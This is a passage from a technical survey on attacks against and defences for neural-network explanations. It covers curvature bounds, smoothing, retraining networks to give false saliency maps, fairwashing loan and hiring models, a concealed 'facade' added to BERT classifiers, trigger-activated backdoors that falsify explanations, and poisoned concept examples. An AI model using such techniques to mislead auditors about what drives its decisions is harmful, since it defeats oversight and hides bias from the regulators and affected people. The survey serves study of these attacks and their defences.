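which ranks the pixels exactly as the gradient does. If a small move within the surface turns n sharply, the surface must bend sharply.

Principal curvatures measure how the surface bends. At any point there are d − 1 perpendicular directions along which the normal tilts straight forwards or backwards as one moves. The rates of tilting are the principal curvatures λ₁, …, λ_{d−1}. They are all zero on a flat plane, and all have size 1/r on a sphere of radius r. The theorem also uses the geodesic distance d_g(p, q), which is the length of the shortest path from p to q that stays on the surface.

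For a network with softplus_β activations, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that

‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ_max| · d_g(p, q) ≤ βC · d_g(p, q),

where λ_max is the principal curvature of greatest size anywhere in the neighbourhood and C depends on the network's weights. The theorem assumes that the level surface near p is in one piece, so that a path from p to q exists, and that the gradient's length stays above some positive number m. It also assumes that the output is exactly the same at p and q. The proof has four steps.

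1. Each entry of the Hessian is a sum of products, and each product contains one second derivative of softplus. The other factors are weights and first derivatives. The first derivative of softplus_β never exceeds 1 and the second never exceeds β/4, so the Hessian's Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is at most β times a constant C̃ that depends on the weights.
2. For two directions u and v within the surface, the bending is −uᵀHv / ‖∇g‖. Differentiating n also produces a term from the change in the gradient's length, but that term points along the gradient, at right angles to the surface, and drops out.
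3. No principal curvature can therefore exceed βC̃/m, which is the constant βC in the theorem.
4. Along the shortest path from p to q, the normal turns by at most |λ_max| per unit of length. Adding this up over the whole path gives the bound.

The two-input example shows when the bound is useful. The level curve max(x₁, x₂) = 1 has a right-angled corner at (1, 1), with p just below the corner and q just to the left of it. Softplus rounds the corner to a bend whose greatest curvature is β/√2. At β = 1 the theorem bounds the change in the normal by 0.71 × 0.014, or about 0.010, and the actual change is also about 0.010. At β = 1000 the curvature is 707 and the bound rises to about 13. The actual change is 1.41, but the bound no longer excludes anything, because two vectors of length 1 differ by at most 2.

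As β grows and the activation approaches a true ReLU, the bound goes to infinity. The theorem therefore guarantees stable maps for networks with little curvature, but it does not prove that a sharply curved network has unstable ones. An individual attack can reveal sharp curvature, because if two inputs a short distance apart along the same level surface have very different normals, the surface must bend sharply somewhere between them. On a folded surface, however, the geodesic distance can be much greater than the straight-line distance, so two pictures may look identical and still be far apart along the surface. Moderate curvature is then enough to give them different maps.

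The parameter β alone does not measure curvature. In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) point out that a network can absorb β into its weights, since softplus₁₀₀₀(t) = softplus₁(1000t)/1000. A network with β = 1 and large enough weights can compute exactly what a network with β = 1000 computes, so only the product βC is meaningful. They found that networks trained from scratch with different values of β do not adjust their weights to compensate.

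The same work also gives a bound that doesn't require the output to stay constant. The change in the gradient between two inputs is the integral of the Hessian along a path connecting them, so its size is at most the path's length times the largest Frobenius norm of the Hessian on the path. The Hessian of a ReLU network is undefined at the kinks, so for these networks the paper considers only paths of constant output and bounds the change in terms of the kinks the path crosses and the size of the weights. In its example with two ReLU units, the path crosses one kink where the second unit switches on and another where the first switches off, and the gradient changes from the first unit's weight vector to the second's.

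### Smoothing the explanation

The factor β in the theorem suggests a defence that needs no retraining, called β-smoothing. The analyst computes the saliency map from a copy of the network with softplus in place of ReLU, and still uses the original network for predictions. Dombrowski and colleagues found that a β of about 1 works well. When they lowered β on a manipulated picture, the map of the original picture reappeared for all six kinds of map they had attacked.

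SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of the picture, has an effect similar to β-smoothing. For a network with a single ReLU unit, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that averaging over a suitable bell-shaped noise distribution gives exactly the gradient of a softplus unit. For deeper networks they have no such proof and rely on the maps looking alike. β-smoothing needs less computation, with one forward and one backward pass where SmoothGrad usually takes 10 to 50.

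*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2020) proves a bound on how fast SmoothGrad's map can change, for networks of any depth. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, SmoothGrad's map of f is the exact gradient of f blurred with that noise. If |f| never exceeds F, this gradient changes by at most 2F/σ² per unit of distance. The bound is loose for realistic attacks. Suppose that F = 1, that pixel values run from 0 to 1, and that σ = 0.15. An attacker who changes every colour value of an ImageNet picture by 8 of its 255 steps moves the picture a distance of about 12. The bound then allows the gradient to change by about 1,080, although no two gradients of the blurred function can differ by more than about 11.

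The evidence that smoothing helps is therefore experimental. Dombrowski and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the defence and ran 100 targeted attacks directly against smoothed maps. The resulting maps were clearly further from their targets than in attacks on unsmoothed maps, and the changes to the pictures were at least as visible. Some manipulation still succeeded, and their 2020 paper describes averaged explanations as not completely safe. Wang and colleagues also attacked several kinds of map directly, and found SmoothGrad more robust than plain or integrated gradients on most measures, especially on ImageNet. In another of their tests, on 200 ImageNet pictures, changes optimised only against plain gradient maps altered the integrated gradients maps much more than the SmoothGrad maps.

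A smoothed map explains a different function, however. At β = 1, the smoothed version of max(x₁, x₂) outputs 1.69 at p, where the original outputs 1.00. As β approaches 0, its gradient approaches (0.5, 0.5) at every input, and such a map is perfectly robust because it no longer depends on the input. In real networks too, some of the gain in robustness may come from discarding information about the network. For DenseNet-121, Dombrowski and colleagues had to start their attack from a higher β because the softplus maps stopped resembling the ReLU maps at lower values. They also remark that at small β, gradient maps look more like guided backpropagation maps, which barely depend on the trained weights.

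*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) calls the difference the explanation gap and defines it as the squared distance between the gradients of the original and the smoothed function, summed over the data. Most smoothing methods leave the smoothed function implicit, so the paper estimates the gap from how much a method changes the map's average spatial frequency, a measure of how fine-grained the map is. For a ReLU network trained on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, the plain gradient scored 0.390 and SmoothGrad 0.286, an estimated gap of 0.104. Integrated gradients had an estimated gap of only 0.007. These estimates can understate the gap, because two quite different maps may have the same average frequency.

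Whether a gap makes the smoothed map worse depends on what the map is for. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) argues that if the derivative fluctuates sharply over tiny distances, its average over a neighbourhood is more meaningful than its value at one point. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) proves that, under certain assumptions, smoothing lowers infidelity, the squared error when the map is used to predict how the output responds to a disturbance.

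A smoothed map can be more faithful than the raw gradient for changes large enough to matter, as the max function shows. Raising or lowering x₁, x₂ or both together by 0.5 from p gives six disturbances. The raw gradient (1, 0) predicts that lowering x₁ will lower the output by 0.5, but the output drops by only 0.01 because x₂ becomes the larger input. Over all six disturbances, the squared errors add up to 0.48 for the raw gradient and 0.24 for the smoothed gradient at β = 1. For disturbances smaller than 0.005, the raw gradient makes no error and the smoothed one does. There is also no guarantee that a particular amount of smoothing suits a particular network.

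### Training networks with less curvature

If a network has little curvature, its plain gradient is stable, so there is no need to explain a substitute for the network. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained their Imagenette network with softplus at β = 0.9 from the start. Its plain gradient scored 0.202 for graininess, well below the ReLU network's SmoothGrad map. There is no explanation gap, because the map is the gradient of the network in use. Applying SmoothGrad to this network changed the score by only 0.005.

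Dombrowski and colleagues tried three changes to training on CIFAR-10 in 2020: softplus activations, weight decay (which keeps the weights small and so reduces C), and a penalty on the Hessian. Computing the whole Hessian would take one backward pass per input value, so they estimated its size from random vectors v, for which ‖Hv‖² averages to the squared Frobenius norm of H. They then added mild random noise to the images and measured the correlation between the maps before and after. The average correlation for gradient maps was 0.32 in an ordinary network and 0.73 in one trained with all three changes. For integrated gradients it rose from 0.53 to 0.82.

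Making explanations more stable reduces accuracy noticeably only when the Hessian penalty is large. With β = 10 and no weight decay, a penalty of 10⁻⁷ gave a correlation of 0.60 and an accuracy of 85.7%. A penalty of 10⁻⁵ raised the correlation to 0.84 at almost the same accuracy, and 10⁻² raised it to 0.94 but cut accuracy to 80.1%.

Random noise is a much easier test than an attack, though. Layer-wise relevance propagation had a correlation of 0.91 under noise in the ordinary network, yet the targeted attack of 2019 manipulated its maps. Wang and colleagues did test their training method against attacks. They penalise the largest eigenvalue of an approximate Hessian of the training loss, which limits how fast the gradient can change in any direction. On 500 CIFAR-10 pictures, the top-k and targeted attacks both changed the maps less than in an ordinary network, by nearly every measure.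 The method protected the maps about as well as adversarial training did, and sometimes better.

Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, object to using the raw Hessian as a measure. Multiplying a function by 10 multiplies its Hessian by 10 without making the function any less linear. They divide by the gradient's length instead:

C_f(x) = ‖∇²f(x)‖ / (‖∇f(x)‖ + ε),

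where ‖∇²f(x)‖ is the size of the Hessian's largest eigenvalue and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. No principal curvature of the level surface can exceed this number, apart from the effect of ε. For a small change δ, the relative change in the gradient is at most about ‖δ‖ · C_f(x). To reduce C_f, they limit how much each linear layer can stretch its input and use a version of softplus whose β the network learns under a penalty. Their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a dataset of tiny pictures in 100 classes, are as follows.

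| Training method | Average curvature C_f | Accuracy | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 270.9 | 77.4% | about 100 |
| Softplus with weight decay | 70.4 | 77.4% | about 100 |
| Low-curvature layers | 69.5 | 77.3% | about 160 |
| Low-curvature layers and a penalty on the gradient | 25.3 | 77.3% | about 350 |
| Adversarial training | 63.8 | 77.0% | about 500 |

The low-curvature networks had less than a tenth of the ordinary network's curvature, with almost no loss of accuracy. Combining softplus with weight decay did as well as using the low-curvature layers alone. Under random noise, the low-curvature networks' gradients were about ten times more stable than the ordinary network's, consistent with the bound.

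The noise in that test had a length between 0.001 and 0.1. Changing every colour value of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8 steps out of 255 is a change of length 1.7 when colour values are scaled from 0 to 1, and at a curvature of 25 the bound then permits the gradient to change by more than 40 times its own length. The experiment shows that training can remove most of the curvature, but what remains may still be enough for an attacker to use. The method of Srinivas and colleagues leaves out self-attention layers, so it does not cover transformers. A smooth activation function alone is evidently not enough to protect transformers, since the vision transformer that Pesce and colleagues attacked has one and was still more vulnerable than their ResNet-18.

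### Whether the method or the network is fragile

Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the fragility to the network rather than the method, since the gradient map is correct both before and after an attack. The training experiments support this view, because the same formula gives unstable maps for an ordinary network and stable ones for a low-curvature network with the same accuracy. The ordinary network therefore had a lot of curvature that its task did not require. Similarly, Etmann and colleagues retrained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with penalties of different strengths on the gradient of the loss, which makes predictions harder to attack, and found that the networks with more robust predictions had saliency maps that lined up better with the picture. Such alignment is a doubtful measure of a good explanation, since an edge detector would also do well on it, but the result still links the quality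 of the maps to a property of the network.

The max function is harder to fit into this view, because a network that outputs the larger of two numbers isn't faulty, and retraining shouldn't remove the corner if the task calls for it. At p the two numbers are almost tied. Someone who wants to know which inputs matter needs to know this, but a derivative at one point can't show it. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) compares two kinds of function. For a linear function, the value and gradient at a single point determine the function everywhere. For a linear function with small, fast wiggles added, the wiggles dominate the gradient. For example, f(x) = x + 0.001 sin(10,000x) never strays more than 0.001 from the line f(x) = x, but its slope swings between −9 and 11. The gradient is correct in both cases, but in the wiggly case it gives no useful information about the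 function beyond the immediate neighbourhood.

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) states that a gradient explanation is completely faithful to a model only if the model has no curvature. The problem therefore lies partly in how people use gradient maps. Anyone who reads one as a statement about importance assumes that the gradient stays roughly constant over a useful distance, and the curvature determines whether it does. Training can make that assumption more nearly true, and someone who receives a finished network can measure C_f at the inputs of interest before relying on the maps.

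Low curvature makes a saliency map stable, but the map can still be false. An attacker who can retrain the network can choose its gradient in directions that lead off the data manifold.

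## Retrained networks with false saliency maps

Training a network for low curvature protects its saliency maps from small changes to the input. Dombrowski and colleagues limit the claims of their 2020 paper to such changes, and Tang and colleagues designed their defence against them too. A company that submits its own network to an auditor can instead change the weights, without altering any input.

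*Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (Heo, Joo and Moon, 2019) describes a developer whose income-prediction network relies on race. Instead of fixing the network, the developer fine-tunes it until its explanations no longer include race, then submits it to the regulator. Heo and colleagues tried this on census data. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) gave high scores to race and sex in the original network. After fine-tuning, both scores had largely vanished and accuracy was essentially the same.

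### Fine-tuning against the explanation

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished network, here with an extra term in the loss:

L = L_C + λ L_F.

L_C is the ordinary classification loss, L_F is a penalty computed from the saliency maps, and λ sets the balance between them. Because the maps depend on the weights, gradient descent can change the maps by adjusting the weights.

The effect of the attack depends on L_F. Heo and colleagues call an attack passive if it makes the maps uninformative, and they built three passive attacks. Location fooling penalises the squared distance between each map and a fixed mask, such as a frame around the edge of the picture, so that every map highlights the frame. Top-k fooling penalises any importance left on the pixels that ranked in the top k percent in the original network. Center-mass fooling rewards moving the map's centre of mass away from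 its original position.

The active attack produces specific false explanations by swapping the saliency maps of two classes. Its penalty pulls the retrained network's map for "African elephant" towards the original network's map for "firetruck", and vice versa. Heo and colleagues computed this penalty on collages containing both an elephant and a fire engine, and the classification loss L_C on the ordinary ImageNet training set. They consider using separate datasets the key to keeping the network's accuracy.

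They edited three ImageNet classifiers (VGG19, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121). Each edit was against either LRP, computed at a late layer, or Grad-CAM, which combines the activations of a late convolutional layer with their gradients into a coarse heatmap. They counted an attack as successful on a picture if the test loss for that picture fell within a range they had set by experiment. The table gives success rates in percent for the passive attacks on 10,000 validation pictures, in the order VGG19 / ResNet-50 / DenseNet-121.

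| Attack | Fine-tuned against | Success against that method | Success against the other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | LRP | 88 / 83 / 27 | 1 / 42 / 36 |
| Location | Grad-CAM | 89 / 97 / 82 | 6 / 1 / 0 |
| Top-k | LRP | 96 / 62 / 54 | 32 / 46 / 62 |
| Top-k | Grad-CAM | 96 / 100 / 98 | 31 / 5 / 2 |
| Center-mass | LRP | 100 / 63 / 52 | 50 / 66 / 67 |
| Center-mass | Grad-CAM | 81 / 67 / 73 | 66 / 1 / 22 |

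A network edited to fool LRP often fooled Grad-CAM as well, but the reverse was rare outside VGG19. Heo and colleagues suggest that the transfer happens because these methods all use gradients in some form, but that doesn't explain why it is mostly from LRP to Grad-CAM.

The active attack's success depended heavily on the network. Fine-tuning VGG19 against LRP swapped the elephant and fire engine maps in about 95% of 200 new collages, and swapped the Grad-CAM maps just as often. On ResNet-50, the swap succeeded against Grad-CAM 76% and 88% of the time for the two classes, but only about a third of the time against LRP. On DenseNet-121, the swap almost never passed the threshold.

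Top-1 accuracy fell by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points across all 24 edited networks. Heo and colleagues do not report how often an edited network gives the same answer as the original, so the two may disagree on more pictures than these figures suggest.

Fine-tuning might also have changed what the network relies on, in which case the new maps would be correct. Heo and colleagues checked this on a DenseNet-121 edited with the top-k attack. They disturbed parts of each picture in the order of importance given by a saliency map and recorded how quickly the class score dropped. With the original network's map, the score dropped equally fast in both networks. With the edited network's own map, it dropped more slowly than with a random order. The edited network therefore still relied on roughly the same parts of the picture as the original, and its new map was false.

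The edit was also hard to detect by adding random noise to the weights, which affected the original and edited networks in much the same way. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 could still be edited to produce false Grad-CAM maps. SmoothGrad was harder to manipulate, since VGG19 lost about 10 points of top-5 accuracy before its SmoothGrad maps looked convincingly false.

### What the data leave undetermined

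Two inputs are enough to show why these edits cost so little accuracy. Suppose that x₂ = x₁ in every data point, perhaps because a table lists the same measurement twice. Consider two scores:

f(x) = x₁

f̃(x) = x₁ + (x₂ − x₁) = x₂

The bracket is zero on all the data, so the two scores agree on every training and test example. Their gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so one saliency map gives all the importance to the first input and the other gives it all to the second. Multiplying the bracket by any number λ gives another score that agrees with them on the data and has gradient (1 − λ, λ). For λ = −99, the gradient is (100, −99).

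The data constrain the gradient only along the line x₂ = x₁. Adding δ to both inputs must raise the score by δ, so the two entries of the gradient must add up to 1. The scores f and f̃ differ off the line, with outputs of 1 and 0 at the point (1, 0), but no test on real data includes that point. Both scores are linear, so low curvature does not prevent this kind of edit.

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) applies the trick to a bank's model that scores loan applicants with a weight of 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income, so gender makes up 90% of the gradient. The bank then adds a column for taxes paid, which is always 0.4 times income, and adds 1000 · (0.4 · income − taxes) to the score. This term is zero for every applicant, so every decision stays the same. The gradient is now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1000 for taxes, so gender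 accounts for less than 0.1% of the gradient's total magnitude.

The general theorem assumes that the data lie on a smooth surface S of dimension d inside the D-dimensional input space, with d much smaller than D. Take any classifier g with bounded derivatives and any target map hᵗ. Then there is another classifier g̃ that equals g everywhere on S, and whose gradient map satisfies

(1/D) Σᵢ (∇g̃(x)ᵢ − hᵗ(x)ᵢ)² ≤ d/D for every x in S,

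with both maps scaled so that their entries lie between −0.5 and 0.5. Anders and colleagues prove the same for the gradient multiplied by the input and for one version of LRP.

The proof chooses coordinates in which the first d directions run along S and the other D − d lead off it. Near S, it defines g̃ as g plus the sum of hᵗᵢ · xᵢ over the directions that lead off S. Those coordinates are zero on S, so the added terms are zero there, but their derivatives equal the target's entries. A standard construction joins these local definitions into one smooth function. Only the d directions along S can contribute an error, each of at most 1, so the average error over all D directions is at most d/D. With Pope and colleagues' highest estimate of d for ImageNet photographs, d/D is about 0.0003.

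That number overstates the attacker's freedom, because the theorem's coordinates are not pixels, and the few directions along the manifold can carry much more than their share of a pixel map. Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, measured this share on handwritten digits they had generated from a known 10-dimensional manifold in a space of 1,024 pixels. They projected each gradient onto the tangent space, the flat space of directions that run along the manifold at that point, and divided the projection's length by the gradient's. This ratio would be about 0.1 for a random vector, and it averaged 0.31 for an ordinary network's gradients. Squaring 0.31 gives about 0.1, so roughly 90% of a typical gradient's squared length still came from directions off the manifold, where the data do not constrain the gradient.

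Gradients can also have meaningless components in these directions without an attacker. Bordt and colleagues prove that an idealised, very wide network can reach zero test error while its gradient lies along the manifold for about half of the inputs and at right angles to it for the other half. In their experiments, gradients became more aligned with the manifold early in training, then less aligned as the network fitted the labels more closely.

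The theorem says that g̃ exists, not that training will find it. Anders and colleagues searched for it by fine-tuning a copy of the network to minimise

Σ ‖g(xᵢ) − g̃(xᵢ)‖² + γ Σ ‖h_g̃(xᵢ) − hᵗ‖²

over the training set. The first sum holds all the outputs in place, which is stricter than the classification loss that Heo and colleagues used. The target was a picture of the number 42. They tested the attack on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the maps of new test pictures did show the 42, with a structural similarity to the target of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. Accuracy fell by at most 0.24 points on the two simpler datasets and by 0.4 to 0.9 points on CIFAR-10. A single edited network gave false maps for plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients at once.

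### Projecting the map onto the data manifold

If the data determine the gradient only along the manifold, an analyst can discard its other components. Anders and colleagues replace the gradient ∇g(x) with P∇g(x), where P projects onto the tangent space at x. On the line x₂ = x₁, the gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1) both become (0.5, 0.5). The bank's two models also have the same projected map, in which gender accounts for about 88% of the total. Any two networks that agree everywhere on the manifold have the same projected gradient there.

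For real pictures, the analyst has to estimate the tangent space. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Anders and colleagues fitted a 30-dimensional flat surface through each picture's nearest neighbours in the training set. CIFAR-10 has too few pictures for a photograph's nearest neighbours to be slight variations of it, so they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each picture to a short code and rebuilds it. They estimated the tangent space from the directions in which the rebuilt picture changes most as the code changes. This took about 48 hours on four graphics processors.

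The projected maps of the original and edited networks looked alike, and were less noisy than the unprojected maps. Anders and colleagues then let the attacker target the projected maps during training. This moved them towards the 42 much less than the same training had moved unprojected maps, and more than doubling the weight γ made little difference.

The repair is hard to apply to large datasets such as ImageNet, where Anders and colleagues say that estimating the tangent space is difficult and takes a lot of computation. They also have no proof that the autoencoder finds the right directions unless it is perfectly trained. Newer work has the same difficulty. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) computes importance along a learned path between a noise distribution and the data, but states that it does not prove the path stays on the data manifold. A proof would need a precise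 definition of the manifold and a test for whether an image lies on it, and nobody has either for photographs.

Projection also discards a real difference between networks. The scores x₁ and x₂ depend on different inputs, and someone who plans to unplug one of two sensors needs to know which one the network uses. The projected map is (0.5, 0.5) for both scores, so it doesn't show this. Bordt and colleagues add that a map along the manifold is not necessarily a good one, since even a random direction in the tangent space looks structured, though it has nothing to do with the network.

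### Methods that query a model on artificial inputs

Some explanation methods need no gradient, and work by running the model on altered copies of an input. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) and SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) both do this. They create many variants x′ of the input x, record the model's answers f(x′), and fit a linear model g that minimises

Σ π(x′) [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g),

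where π gives the variants their weights and Ω penalises complicated models. The coefficients of g are the explanation. LIME adds random noise to each feature. SHAP replaces a random subset of the features with values from a background dataset. In the two-input example, both methods would query points such as (1, 0), where the model's owner is free to choose the answer.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built a classifier that does this deliberately:

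e(x) = f(x) if x looks like real data, and ψ(x) otherwise.

Here f is a biased classifier and ψ an unbiased one. A random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, was trained to tell real records from altered copies. Geirhos and colleagues use the same idea to manipulate feature visualizations.

"Fooling LIME and SHAP" tested its attack on three datasets: 6,172 criminal defendants from the COMPAS risk-score data, 1,994 US communities with their crime rates, and 1,000 German loan applicants. The biased classifier f used only race in the first two and only gender in the third. The innocent classifier ψ used an unrelated feature. LIME ranked the unrelated feature first for every test case in the defendant and community data, and for 91% of the loan applicants. For one defendant, the attack changed the coefficient of race from −0.42 to 0 and that of the unrelated feature to 0.42.

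SHAP was harder to fool than LIME. The attack moved the importance away from race or gender for 84% of the defendants, 85% of the loan applicants and all the communities. When ψ used two unrelated features instead of one, success fell to 67% for defendants and 71% for communities. SHAP's variants resemble real data more closely than LIME's, so the detector made more mistakes on real people. The classifier built to fool LIME gave the same answer as f on every test case, but the one built to fool SHAP agreed with f on only 91% of defendants, 80% of loan applicants and 75% of communities, so the attack on SHAP partly changes the behaviour it is meant to hide.

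These attacks have to preserve the decisions on real data, so they can't hide patterns in those decisions. A regulator who counted the decisions of Slack and colleagues' biased classifier by race would see the discrimination. The regulator would need real records that include race, however, and Heo and colleagues point out that system owners typically do not disclose their training data.

Later defences mostly try to exclude the artificial inputs from the calculation or to detect the model's abnormal outputs on them. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) counts only inputs from regions where real data are sufficiently common. The analyst can find these regions by training a detector of unusual inputs, much as the attacker does. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) weights each output by how likely the input is.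 Its test used a network fine-tuned so that "sex" had the opposite effect off the data manifold, while predictions stayed the same on over 99% of test points. The weighted scores fell only slightly. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) looks for outputs that differ abnormally from those for similar inputs. It detected the attack of Slack and colleagues and largely restored the correct explanations, more easily for SHAP than for LIME, but it did not consider an attacker who uses the trick only some of the time.

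*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) introduces AXE, a newer score that judges the finished explanation without artificial inputs. AXE measures how well a nearest-neighbour model can predict the network's answers from only the features that the explanation ranks highest. If race decides every answer and the explanation lists other features, the prediction fails. AXE rated the correct explanation above the false one in every replay of the attack, and *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) reports the same result. This case is easy because a single feature determined the biased classifier's answers. When two features carry the same information, as in the two-input example, either one predicts the answers equally well, so AXE can't distinguish them.

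### Text classifiers with a facade

An attacker has even more freedom to manipulate gradients with text than with images. A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector called an embedding, and only a fixed list of embeddings occurs. Real inputs are therefore isolated points, and the data determine the model's output at those points but not its slope between them. The data manifold would have no directions to project a gradient onto.

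Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, attacked classifiers built on BERT, a transformer pre-trained on text. They first tried to retrain the classifier directly, as Heo and colleagues had done, but this noticeably reduced its accuracy. They then trained a small second network, the facade, and added its output to that of the original:

f̃(x) = f(x) + g(x).

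The facade model g gives nearly the same score to every class, so it hardly affects the prediction. It is also trained to have steep gradients at chosen tokens, either the first token or stop words such as "the" and "of". It can do both because its output varies rapidly by tiny amounts.

To hide the facade, an attacker can merge the two networks layer by layer into one. Each of the merged network's weight matrices contains the two original matrices as blocks, with zeros elsewhere. Shuffling the rows and columns and adding a little noise to the zeros disguises this structure. The merged network is the same size as standard BERT-large and runs on the same code.

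The manipulated model's predictions matched the original's on 99% of sentences in a sentiment task and 98% in a task about whether one sentence follows from another. In the sentiment task, the share of sentences whose most important token was a stop word according to plain gradients rose from 14% to 97%. With SmoothGrad, it reached 96%. In question answering, the share was only 41% for plain gradients, and exact-match accuracy fell from 77.0% to 73.4%.

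The edit also hid a bias in a classifier that Wang and colleagues trained to tell surgeons' biographies from physicians', using data with few female surgeons or male physicians. In the gradient map, gender pronouns received 15% more importance than the average token before the edit and 56% less afterwards. They took the facade from the sentiment task, so an attacker could reuse one facade for many models.

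The manipulation had little effect on integrated gradients. In the sentiment task, a stop word ranked first in 10% of sentences both before and after, and gender pronouns still stood out in the biographies. The method's scores must add up to the change in output between the neutral baseline and the real input. The facade's output barely changes, so its steep slopes largely cancel. But when Wang and colleagues also retrained the original classifier to have small gradients, so that the facade's gradients had less to compete with, a stop word ranked first in 47% of sentences.

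### Fooling several methods at once, and only on command

Wang and colleagues recommend checking a model with several explanation methods that differ as much as possible, and *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations* (2020) proposes combining methods to resist altered inputs. Both approaches work only if an attack on one method has a limited effect on the others.

*You Shouldn't Trust Me* (2020) retrained classifiers with a penalty on the gradient for one chosen feature. This hid the feature's influence from six explanation methods at once, including integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP, with little loss of accuracy. The paper also shows that a model can be arbitrarily unfair without depending on the sensitive feature, since other features can act as proxies for it. Even a correct map that gives gender no weight is therefore poor evidence that the decisions are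 fair.

Heo and colleagues' networks lost a lot of accuracy when trained to fool SmoothGrad, but SmoothGrad was easier to fool in a later experiment. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) reports training networks so that their gradients highlighted the top left corner of every picture. On a task built from handwritten digits, accuracy did not change, and the SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps became unreadable, although the training had targeted only the plain gradient.

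An attacker can also train a network to produce false saliency maps only when the input contains a trigger. Fang and Choromanska (2020) did this with image classifiers in *Backdoor Attacks on the DNN Interpretation System*, using a particular pattern in the picture as the trigger. Existing tools for finding such triggers did not detect it. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) uses a trigger to change both the prediction and the explanation. In a malware detector, for instance, the trigger makes the detector classify a malicious program as harmless, and the explanation points the analyst to harmless features of the program. An auditor who checked the maps only on ordinary inputs would see nothing wrong.

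## Altered example images that change concept vectors

The attacks on saliency maps changed either the input or the network. Concept vectors can also be attacked through the example images used to compute them. An attacker can alter these images without changing the network, so its predictions stay the same.

*Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (Brown and Kvinge, 2021, revised 2022) describes an attack that alters concept examples. Brown and Kvinge treat a concept-based method as a function of the network, the concept examples, the non-concept examples, and whatever the analyst wants to explain, such as a set of zebra photographs. Concept examples take human effort to collect, so the sets are small and people often reuse them across analyses, even when the network and the photographs change. Concepts in Broden, a widely used collection, have about 50 pictures on average,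 according to *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025).

Forty manipulated pictures of stripes can produce a false score for every class and every network tested with them, whereas a manipulated photograph of a truck produces only one false saliency map. Brown and Kvinge call the concept examples a single point of failure for this reason. Labels for sparse autoencoder latents also often rest on a few examples.

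The attacker needs a copy of the network, or of a similar one, and a way to change the concept pictures before or after the analyst collects them. The companies in the previous section wanted a bad network to look good, but Brown and Kvinge mostly imagine an attacker who wants a good network to look bad. In their example, a classifier ought to rely on the colour red to recognise North American stop signs. An attacker could make "red" look unimportant to it, or "blue sky" look important, and the operators might then withdraw a network that works.

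### How the examples determine the vector

Kim and colleagues fit a linear classifier to find the concept vector, but there is a simpler recipe that makes the dependence on the pictures easier to see. It subtracts one average from another:

v = (mean activation of the concept pictures) − (mean activation of the non-concept pictures).

*Concept Activation Vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) shows that several ways of computing a concept vector give nearly the same direction. FastCAV subtracts the mean of all the pictures, which shortens v without changing its direction. Ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty on large weights, gets closer to that direction as the penalty grows.

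Suppose a layer has two units, one that responds to stripes and one that responds to cloth. The concept pictures for "striped" are all photographs of striped shirts, and their mean activation is (2, 2). On zebra photographs, stripes raise the "zebra" score and cloth lowers it, so the gradient of the score is (1, −1). The table gives the concept vector for three sets of non-concept pictures, along with its sensitivity, which is its dot product with that gradient.

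| Non-concept pictures | Mean activation | Concept vector | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in plain clothes | (0, 1) | (2, 1) | +1 |
| Fences and ploughed fields | (1, 0) | (1, 2) | −1 |
| Rolls of plain cloth | (0, 2) | (2, 0) | +2 |

The first two vectors are only 37 degrees apart, but they fall on opposite sides of the boundary where the sensitivity changes sign. If the gradient is the same on every zebra photograph, the TCAV score is 1 with the first set and 0 with the second, even though the network and the striped shirts are the same. Only the third set isolates stripes, because it contains as much cloth as the concept pictures do. To isolate a concept, the non-concept pictures would have to match the concept pictures in everything else, and a random sample of photographs rarely does.

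### Pushing the concept pictures

Brown and Kvinge call their attack token pushing, after their word for concept examples, "tokens". Let f(x) be the activations of picture x at a chosen layer. For each concept picture xᵢ, the attacker looks for a small change δᵢ that minimises

‖f(xᵢ + δᵢ) − μ‖, subject to ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ 8/255.

The limit is the same 8 steps out of 255 that Ghorbani and colleagues used, and the search takes 20 gradient steps.

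The attack's effect depends on the choice of μ. In the untargeted version, μ is the average activation, or centroid, of 1,000 random ImageNet pictures unrelated to the concept. In the targeted version, μ is the centroid of a different concept. If the altered corgi pictures have activations near the centroid of honeycomb textures, an analyst trying to fit a corgi vector gets roughly the honeycomb vector instead.

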